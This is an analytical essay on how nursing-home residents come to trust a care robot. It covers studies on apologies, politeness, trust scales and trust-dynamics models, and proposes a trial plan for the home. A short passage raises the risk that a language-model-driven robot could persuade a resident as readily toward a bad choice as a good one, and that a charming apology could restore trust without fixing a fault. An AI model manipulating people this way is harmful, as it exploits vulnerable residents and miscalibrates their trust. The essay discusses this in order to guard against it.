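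A newer experiment supports the general point with different people and robots. Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, tested 59 engineering students. One group worked with a robot arm that fetched coloured cubes, and the other steered a wheeled robot through a maze. Each student met four versions of one robot, which was either polite or strict and either correct or faulty. Students liked the polite, correct version best, but rated the strict, correct version above the polite, faulty one.

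The two robots made different kinds of mistake, though. The strict robot brought the cubes in an unhelpful order, while the polite robot let the student choose a colour and then brought a different one. Offering someone a choice and ignoring it may annoy them more than never asking, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of politeness from the effect of the kind of mistake. It is still a good warning for the fetching robot. If it asks Mrs Huber whether she would like to come and then ignores her answer, asking makes matters worse.

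### Repairing trust and talking people round

Designers often want a robot to win back trust after it fails. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues studied this in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), with 30 people and a four-legged robot. The robot delivered bricks for a small wall in one task and counted the bricks in a store in the other. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The researchers measured trust repeatedly with a questionnaire to track how it changed.

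Trust rose after successes and dropped sharply after failures. After the robot apologized, people regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. If someone's trust had fallen from 80 points to 60, a 44% recovery would bring it back to about 69. Trust may also recover by itself, so measuring the apology's effect would require a comparison with a failure after which the robot said nothing.

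The gains in trust came mostly from questions about interaction and communication, while belief in the robot's competence recovered only in part. That seems reasonable, because an apology shows that the robot can communicate, not that it can now count bricks. If the robot later misreads the therapy timetable, a sad face could restore Mrs Huber's trust without fixing the fault, which would leave her trust higher but less well calibrated.

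Wacquez and colleagues distinguish failures of ability, integrity and benevolence. A robot that mishears "dizzy" as "busy" fails in ability, and better microphones may help. If it breaks a promise of silence, it fails in integrity, and the home has to stop it from making such promises. It fails in benevolence if it seems to mean harm, for example by blocking a resident's way. If the robot apologised in the same words for all three, Mrs Huber could not tell from the apology whether the problem would happen again.

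A robot that talks well may be able to persuade people without earning their trust. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debates and fundraising are very different from nursing home care, so the result doesn't show how persuasive a robot would be there. But a robot run by a language model might have some of this skill, and it could persuade Mrs Huber to go to therapy that morning equally well whether going was a good idea or a bad one.

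High attendance is therefore weak evidence that residents trust the robot, and it doesn't show that the robot deserves their trust. The home should set rules that limit how much the robot tries to persuade residents. For example, if Mrs Huber has agreed that the robot may encourage her once after she refuses therapy, it can mention one true benefit of the therapy but should then stop, even if its language model could produce better arguments.

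### What a nursing home should do

Before the robot arrives, the home should limit its tasks. It could let the robot announce appointments and guide residents, but not advise them about medicines or judge whether a symptom is serious. Masala and Giorgi describe an experiment that shows why this limit matters. Older adults who had heard a robot recommend supplements put more trust in its later recommendations about medicines for more severe conditions than did those who had only heard it describe supplements. Recommending supplements may have made the robot seem more expert, although it had not shown that it knew about medicines.

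Public opinion also favours limits. Aymerich-Franch and Gómez (2024), in *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, surveyed 1,092 people about 26 tasks. Respondents were most negative about robots that decide which patients are urgent or refuse people entry to a building. Support was slightly lower for robots caring for people whom respondents considered more vulnerable, but the correlations were weak, mostly between −0.07 and −0.17. The respondents' average age was 28 and only six were retired, so a care home still has to ask its own residents. A survey also can't show which tasks are safe.

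The home should then show residents the robot's limits before they form habits. On a practice visit, a carer could mumble a sentence so that the robot misunderstands it, and explain that this will happen again. The evidence for this step is mixed. Half of the people in the evacuation study had just seen the robot navigate badly and followed it anyway, so demonstrating a failure may not be enough. But in Wang and colleagues' study, an open robot made people less likely to blame the user's memory. A carer should therefore also tell residents what to do when they disagree with the robot. If the robot says therapy is at ten and Mrs Huber remembers eleven, she can check the printed timetable on her wall or press the call button.

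Once the robot is working, every carer on the ward should know how to stop it, cancel a request and take over a conversation without having to find the manager first. None of the experiments above tested whether this prevents harm, but it is justified because they show that many people do as the robot says when they have only the robot to go by. The home also needs to control who can change the robot's information. Of the 35 participants who suspected that somebody had altered the medicine time in Wang and colleagues' video, 12 would still have followed the robot. A log of who made each change would let a nurse find such an alteration before a resident acts on it.

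The home should plan its response to errors before any occur. If the robot gives a resident the wrong time, it can say so plainly and give the right one. A staff member should then check on the resident, explain what happened and turn off the faulty function until someone has tested the repair. Naderi and colleagues' results suggest that acknowledging the error helps, and the studies by Giorgi and Kumar suggest that charm won't replace a repair. No experiment described here compares an apology from a robot with one from a nurse, but Ryan's argument still supports involving the nurse because she, unlike the robot, can take responsibility.

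Residents also differ in how much a robot's failures bother them. In *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, about 56% of the group that trained with a robot attached little importance to its failures or put up with them, and 44% considered them a problem. A resident who tolerates every failure may need a warning more than one who complains.

Finally, the home should check again later. It could talk to residents after a week, a month and three months, and after every software update that changes what the robot says or does. Naderi and colleagues found that trust changed with each success and failure, so a single survey in the first week would soon be out of date. But their study took place in a laboratory, and most of the others lasted a single session. These studies provide no evidence on whether residents' trust becomes better calibrated as they get used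 to a robot, or on how often a home should check, so the intervals suggested here are a matter of judgement.

### What BS 8611 and ISO 13482 can vouch for

A manufacturer may answer questions about trust by pointing to ISO 13482, a 2014 international standard that sets safety requirements for personal care robots. The fetching robot would probably count as a "mobile servant robot", a category which includes robots that move around and exchange information with people. The standard covers physical dangers such as collisions, falling over, faulty batteries and failure to stop. Independent bodies can certify that a robot meets the standard, and a certificate is good evidence that someone has examined these dangers.

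Meeting the standard does not show that the robot understands "I was dizzy", keeps what it is told private or stops asking after someone refuses. The standard excludes robots that are medical devices. If the manufacturer adds a function that assesses symptoms, the robot may fall under medical device law, and the home should ask which rules the manufacturer has followed.

BS 8611, a British guide published in 2016 and revised in 2023, covers more of Mrs Huber's worries. It helps designers look for ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive dependence on a robot, and reduce the risks much as engineers reduce physical ones. But it offers guidance rather than requirements that a robot can pass or fail. A manufacturer that says it has followed BS 8611 should be able to show which hazards it considered and what it changed as a result. A buyer of the fetching robot could ask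 to see what the manufacturer recorded about residents who believe the robot over their own memory.

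## Measuring trust

A manufacturer can list "residents believe the robot over their own memory" as a hazard, but someone has to measure trust to find out how many residents do. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025), in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, reviewed 47 studies of older adults and such robots. In 24, researchers used a validated questionnaire, meaning one tested to see whether it measures what it is meant to. In 18 they wrote their own questions, and in two they used machine learning.

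Almost half of the studies took place in laboratories and only 11% in people's homes. In about half, participants interacted with an actual robot, while in the rest they saw pictures, videos or simulations, or no robot at all. Most of the older participants were healthy. Studies usually paired one person with one robot, although in nursing homes a carer is often nearby. Of the studies with validated questionnaires, 14 used them only after the interaction and five only at the start, so only the other five could show whether participants' trust had changed.

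If a manufacturer cites a trust score, the nursing home should ask who gave it and where. A score from healthy 70-year-olds who spent an hour in a laboratory is weak evidence of how much Mrs Huber will trust the robot at twenty to ten after a bad night.

### Acceptance and attitude

Many of these questionnaires measure something other than trust. The two that Gul and colleagues found most often were the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology and the Almere model, which adapts it to assistive robots for older people. Both measure acceptance, which is roughly a person's willingness to use a technology, and treat trust as one topic among many, alongside usefulness, enjoyment and anxiety. One version of the Almere questionnaire has 39 items on ten topics, and its trust item is "I would trust the robot if it gave me advice".

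People can accept a robot's help without trusting it with anything private. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra, 2026) found signs of this in an online survey of 235 adults, mostly from the Lisbon area. Respondents' emotional trust in care robots was substantially lower than their belief that the robots would be useful. They were also more willing to accept help with shopping or medicines than with bathing or dressing. A single acceptance score would hide this difference between tasks.

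Attitude scales can also be confused with measures of trust. Gul and colleagues list the Negative Attitude Towards Robots Scale among the questionnaires that examine trust explicitly, but it measures how people feel about robots in general. Someone may dislike robots and still trust the one that has taken her to therapy for three months. In another of the reviewed studies, researchers asked people whether they would be afraid of an elderly relative breaking something on the robot, and used the answer as a sign of trust. But people could say yes because their relative is clumsy, even if they trust the robot.

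Researchers can easily ask about a different kind of trust from the one they want to measure. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, sorted experiments from 2018 and 2019 by whether the definition of trust, the research question and the measure concerned a robot's performance or its relation to people. If a care home's staff want to know whether Mrs Huber would confide in the robot, they learn little by asking her whether it can find her room.

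Researchers also disagree about whether they are measuring trust at all. Wacquez and colleagues suspect that many robot researchers who believe they are studying trust are studying reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) argue in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that a study which records only reliance doesn't measure trust, because trust is an attitude. A home can avoid most of this dispute by recording what residents think separately from what they do, and never combining the two.

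### Four scales compared

A manufacturer might cite any of four trust scales. The first is a checklist for trust in automation that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. The second is the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction), and the third is the Almere model's trust item. The newest is the MDMT, which Malle and Ullman (2023) describe in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*.

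| Scale | Items | What they cover | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues' checklist | 12 | Seven statements of trust and five of distrust | Which tasks someone trusts the system with |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI, short form | 14 | Mainly how much of the time the robot performs well | Whether it treats people decently |
| Almere trust item | 1 | Willingness to trust the robot's advice | Which advice, and whether it is any good |
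| MDMT, version 2 | 20 | Performance and moral qualities | Particular promises, such as keeping a remark private |

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and one machine worked well while the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot made false claims, such as that the sky is brown.

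Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the ratings better than a single score, but both versions exceeded the usual limit of 0.06 on a common measure of misfit (0.103 for two scores and 0.157 for one). The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, whereas exact opposites would give −1. These results are a good reason to report both scores, but they don't prove that trust and distrust are two different feelings, since negatively worded statements often group together simply because of their wording.

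Suppose Mrs Huber trusts the robot to find the way but distrusts it with secrets. On the checklist's scale from 1 to 7, her seven trust items average 6 and her five distrust items average 5. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust items, so that 5 becomes 3, and average all twelve: (7 × 6 + 5 × 3) / 12 = 4.75. That score looks like mild approval and doesn't show her serious worry about secrets.

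On the Trust Perception Scale, people estimate, for instance, what percentage of the time the robot is reliable, and a home can usefully compare this with the robot's log. Naderi and colleagues chose the 14-item form partly because researchers can repeat it during an experiment. However, *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) points out that the makers of this scale and of the MDMT took their items from existing literature and earlier scales. It argues that the way they tested the items may not produce a measure that works when people deal with a robot, and proposes developing one with the people concerned.

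The MDMT grew out of people's own sorting of words. In the study behind the second version, 92 people sorted 41 terms related to trust into between two and six groups and could then name the groups. Although fewer groups would have been less work, 74% used at least four. Their most frequent labels matched five dimensions, each of which now has four items. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), which used the scale with a small humanoid, lists them all:

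| Part | Dimension | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

When people rate an actual robot or person, the five dimensions are harder to tell apart. Malle and Ullman report that correlations between them are often above 0.5 and that statistical analysis typically sorts them into only two groups, performance and moral. A buyer can therefore put some weight on those two scores but has reason to be cautious about the five separate ones. In Ullman's dissertation, news about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence ratings more than the others, which is some evidence for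 the finer division. HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), an expert review of the second version, found no test of validity in the paper itself and notes that much of the detail is in Ullman's dissertation. Malle and Ullman also call for more validation.

Measuring performance trust and moral trust separately can matter. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports an experiment in which a small humanoid robot deliberately violated people's trust. Ratings of moral trust dropped significantly (p = 0.003), but the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). With usable data from only 14 people, the experiment can't show that performance trust was unaffected. Still, a home that measured only performance trust could have missed most of the loss of trust.

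### Whether a robot can be "ethical" or "sincere"

Mrs Huber can say whether the robot is predictable, but she may not know how to answer when asked whether it is sincere. Older adults in an earlier study found that such words didn't fit how they thought about a household robot. The MDMT therefore has a "Does Not Fit" option for every item. Malle and Ullman report that people choose this option more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items.

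People's use of a "not applicable" option also depends on the situation. In one experiment, people who read about a robot guiding an evacuation from a fire often marked items such as "This robot is principled" as not applicable, either to that robot or to robots in general. When the scenario changed to a game with a humanoid robot, the frequency of these answers changed, even for items that people had said applied to no robot. So the answer "not applicable to robots in general" seems to reflect a less settled view of robots than its wording suggests.

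Without the option to mark an item as not fitting, a middling answer is ambiguous. One resident may choose the midpoint for "sincere" because she finds the robot moderately sincere, and another because she thinks a machine can't be sincere or insincere. The option removes this ambiguity but creates a smaller problem, because an average may then be based on very few answers. If Mrs Huber gives the robot 6 for "has integrity" and marks the other three ethical items as not fitting, her average for the dimension is 6, based on one answer. Anyone who reports moral trust should therefore also report how many answers it is based on.

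Véliz would say that no current robot is sincere, because nothing matters to it. The question may still be reasonable if residents take "sincere" to mean that the robot does what it says it will do, but then it is better to ask about that conduct directly: "If the robot says it won't repeat something, will it keep to that?" Mrs Huber can answer this without deciding whether robots have minds, and an engineer can check her answer.

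### Measuring what people do

Questionnaires can't show whether people would act on their opinions. Naderi and colleagues therefore also let participants choose whether to delegate to the robot again. In one study that Gul and colleagues reviewed, researchers recorded whether people followed a robot's instructions in an escape game, and counted doing so as trust.

The simplest behavioural measure is compliance, the share of a robot's suggestions that a person follows. It can badly mislead. For example, if a robot makes 80 right suggestions and 20 wrong ones, and a user follows 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones, compliance is 90% even though the user followed most of the wrong suggestions.

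- Compliance = all suggestions followed / all suggestions = (76 + 14) / 100 = 90%
- Errors accepted = wrong suggestions followed / all wrong suggestions = 14 / 20 = 70%
- Good advice rejected = right suggestions refused / all right suggestions = 4 / 80 = 5%

A compliance of 90% sounds like a success, yet the user accepts 70% of the robot's errors. The second figure measures overreliance and the third underreliance. Two other invented users show how much the first figure can hide:

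| User | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | Compliance | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows nine in ten, whatever the robot suggests | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 90% |
| The user above | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 90% | 70% |
| Follows all the good advice and half of the bad | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 90% | 50% |

The difference between how often a user follows right suggestions and how often she follows wrong ones shows how well she tells them apart. This difference is 0 percentage points for the user in the first row, 25 for the user in the second and 50 for the user in the last. If every suggestion is a choice between two options, the user in the middle row is right 82 times (76 good suggestions followed and 6 bad ones refused). She would have been right 80 times by following every suggestion, so her own judgement adds very little.

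A person who does what a robot says may not be relying on it. If Mrs Huber already believes that therapy is at ten and the robot announces ten, she may set off because of her own belief. Researchers therefore often ask people for their own answer first, then count how often they switch to the robot's.

Different measures can also rank the same partners differently. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), 34 people worked with a partner described as a robot and 33 with one described as human. The robot had a higher reliance rate (0.28 against 0.22) and a higher MDMT score (3.87 against 3.31), but the human had a higher trust rating during the task (3.66 against 3.30). Each difference is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain any of them. A manufacturer with results like these could still report only the measure on which its product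 scored better.

#### Heartbeats and distance

Gul and colleagues propose combining questionnaires with behavioural and physiological measures, because some older people find it hard to report their own experience accurately. The behavioural measures are the robot's response time, the number of smooth exchanges, how often the person interrupts, and how far the person stays from the robot. The physiological measures are heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size and brain activity.

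The aim is sensible, but several of these measures are poor signs of trust. The robot's response time may influence trust, but it doesn't measure anything the user does. The review supports measuring the user's pupils with a finding that people trust partners whose pupils dilate, but that finding is about the partner's pupils. Mrs Huber may stand close to the robot because she is hard of hearing, or interrupt it because she knows what it is about to say. Her heart may beat faster from fear, the walk or whatever made her dizzy, and some blood pressure medicines slow it down. Naderi and colleagues also warn that physiological signals are difficult to interpret. A nursing home can do without these signals, especially if residents would have to wear sensors on the way to physiotherapy.

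### Trust that changes with experience

A questionnaire at the end of an experiment gives a snapshot. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model that predicts a person's trust after each success or failure. It uses two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

The result lies between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust). Each success adds a weight to α and each failure adds a weight to β. The starting values and the weights differ from person to person, and the model estimates them from the trust people report.

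In an invented example, Mrs Huber starts with α = 2 and β = 2, so her predicted trust is 0.5. Each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3. The robot announces the time correctly nine times and then incorrectly once.

1. After nine successes, α = 11 and β = 2, so trust is 11/13 = 0.85.
2. After the failure, α = 11 and β = 5, so trust is 11/16 = 0.69.

The robot was right nine times out of ten, a reliability of 0.9, so her trust is about 0.21 too low if it is meant to match the robot's record. About half of the gap comes from her neutral start and half from the extra weight of the failure. With equal weights, she would be at 11/14 = 0.79. The neutral start matters less as experience accumulates, but the weights continue to matter. If the robot stays at 0.9, her trust settles at

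(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.75

For her trust to reach 0.9 in the long run, the robot would have to be right about 96% of the time. Her caution may be reasonable, because if one error harms her more than one success helps her, she has good reason to count failures more heavily. The model's trust value combines her estimate of how often the robot is right with how much its errors matter to her, so the home should be careful about calling the difference between that value and the robot's actual reliability undertrust.

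Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, with an average age of 24, who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 rounds and reported their trust after each round. For most of them, failures affected trust more than successes did. The model's predictions were off by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it received a trust report every second round, by about 0.07 with a report every tenth round, and by 0.085 with one every twenty-fifth round. Most people's trust settled down as the model predicted, but some people's swung widely, and four participants reported very low trust almost throughout, regardless of how the drones performed. A home should expect a few residents with similarly low trust and not treat it as a fault to correct.

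The model also assumes that people see at once whether the robot has succeeded. This is a serious limitation for the robot's most delicate task, passing on symptoms to the nurse. Suppose Mrs Huber tells the robot about a symptom on ten occasions, and three of the messages never reach the nurse. If nothing bad happens and she doesn't notice the failures, she counts ten successes and her trust rises to 12/14 = 0.86, although the robot's actual reliability is 0.7. She now trusts it too much because she couldn't see its failures, not because of a cheerful manner or a poor memory.

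Guo and Yang also assume that a robot's ability stays the same, but a software update can change it. People also learn from others' experience, so *TIP* (2023) extends the model to let one person's trust change when another person reports theirs. In a nursing home, a carer who tells Mrs Huber that the robot is marvellous may affect her trust before the robot has done anything for her. The extended model assumes that people report their trust truthfully, but a carer might exaggerate to have a quieter morning.

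### A robot that responds to frustration

Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, used trust scales alongside records of what people and robots did. They invited 29 people to play a detective game with a small wheeled robot that ran without a hidden operator. Players had to identify a culprit among 24 suspects by asking yes-or-no questions of the robot, which had the answers. They then had to work out a location from technical logs, and could ask the robot for general help.

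One version of the robot responded to signs of hesitation or frustration with encouragement and offers of help. The neutral version gave brief, task-related replies and otherwise helped only when asked. Heron and Lau's main analysis covers 24 people.

| Measure | Responsive robot (14 people) | Neutral robot (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration scale (0 to 100) | 67 | 39 |
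| Trust Perception Scale-HRI (0 to 100) | 77 | 59 |
| Overall accuracy in the game | 66% | 60% |
| Players who found the culprit | 9 | 3 |
| Exchanges in which the robot encouraged the player | 36% | 0% |
| Exchanges in which the robot gave helpful guidance | 84% | 68% |

Both trust scores were significantly higher for the responsive robot, but overall accuracy was not. Heron and Lau conclude that the quality of the interaction shaped trust more than success in the task did. That is plausible, and it means a home can't infer from a high trust score that a robot helps people do better. But the responsive robot also gave more helpful guidance and made fewer unhelpful contributions (2% of exchanges against 8%), so it may have deserved some of the extra trust. To find out, the researchers would have needed to count how often players accepted right and wrong answers from each robot. The responsive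 robot also took about a fifth longer to reply, which is another reason not to use a robot's speed as a measure of trust.

The main analysis leaves out five people because speech recognition failed in more than 60% of their exchanges, so the robot had hardly any conversation to respond to. When Heron and Lau included everyone, the estimated advantage of the responsive robot fell from about 15 points to 7 on the first scale and from 13 to 7 on the second, and it was no longer certain that the robot had any advantage. The exclusion makes sense for studying the effect of responsiveness when it works. But a nursing home can't exclude residents whose speech its robot can't recognize, so the smaller figures are the better guide for a buyer. Even these figures come from a pilot study in which no-shows partly disrupted the random assignment to the two robots.

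### A test plan for the nursing home

Suppose the home has 40 residents and wants to try the fetching robot for three months. No published study prescribes the plan below, and its thresholds are judgements, so another home could set them differently.

The trial should include every resident whom the robot would fetch, including those with dementia, poor hearing or a dislike of robots, if they or their representatives agree. It should also include therapists and carers on all shifts. Staff should interview residents alone, since a carer's enthusiasm may influence their answers. For residents who can't answer questions, a carer can record whether they turn away, become agitated or go along calmly. A relative can add observations but shouldn't fill in a trust questionnaire on a resident's behalf.

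The home first needs to measure how well the robot performs each task, because nobody can judge whether people's trust in it is well calibrated without that figure. To test how it reports symptoms, staff can read out 100 prepared remarks in the way residents talk, some with a symptom and some without, and record which ones reach the nurse's screen. They can use the same session to test whether the robot accepts a refusal and keeps to what it has said about privacy.

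Staff then ask residents what they expect: "If you told the robot ten times that you were dizzy, how many times would the nurse hear about it?" If Mrs Huber answers nine and the robot passes on 70% of such remarks, she overestimates it by 20 percentage points. Staff should ask her separately about appointment times. Carers can also fill in the ten-item short form of the MDMT, which has a "Does Not Fit" option and which Malle and Ullman recommend for repeated use.

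The home has to stage some errors to see what residents do when the robot is wrong, because real errors are too rare. If the robot gets 98 of 100 appointment times right, a resident with three appointments a week would hear only one wrong time in about four months. In a practice session, a carer can explain that some announcements will be wrong and that nobody will miss therapy. The robot then announces several right times and one wrong one, with the printed timetable in view. The warning will make residents more alert than usual, so they should catch errors more often than they would in daily life. If many of them still follow the wrong announcement, the home has good reason to worry.

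Staff should test the robot's performance before any resident meets it and after every software update. They can ask residents what they expect of the robot before it arrives, after the practice session and at each follow-up talk during the three months. The nurse should review refusals, missed symptoms and complaints every week.

**When to stop.**

| Result | What the home does |
|---|---|
| The robot repeats a remark it had said it would keep private, or asks again after the agreed limit | Takes it out of service until the manufacturer has found and repaired the cause |
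| A resident no longer tells the nurse about symptoms because she has told the robot | Stops using the robot to report symptoms, and has a nurse ask every resident directly |
| At least 10 of 20 residents follow the wrong announcement in the practice session | Lets the robot announce times only when a carer is there to confirm them |
| Residents overestimate a function by 20 percentage points or more on average | Suspends the function until staff have explained its limits and asked again |
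| A resident is frightened or keeps turning away | Sends a person to fetch her from then on |

The limit of 10 in 20 separates good results from bad ones fairly well. A group of 20 would reach it only about 5% of the time if residents in general would follow 30% of wrong announcements, and about 98% of the time if they would follow 70%. With only five residents, the home could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

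If a robot loses messages, residents are right to distrust it, and the home should repair it before trying to change their minds. If the robot works well and residents still ignore it, nobody is in danger, but the home may be paying for a machine it doesn't need.

A good average questionnaire score should never outweigh one of these results. The manager should write down the limits before the trial begins, because after three months of reorganised rotas and paid invoices, it will be tempting to explain a bad result away. The manager should also name someone on each shift who may stop the robot without asking first.
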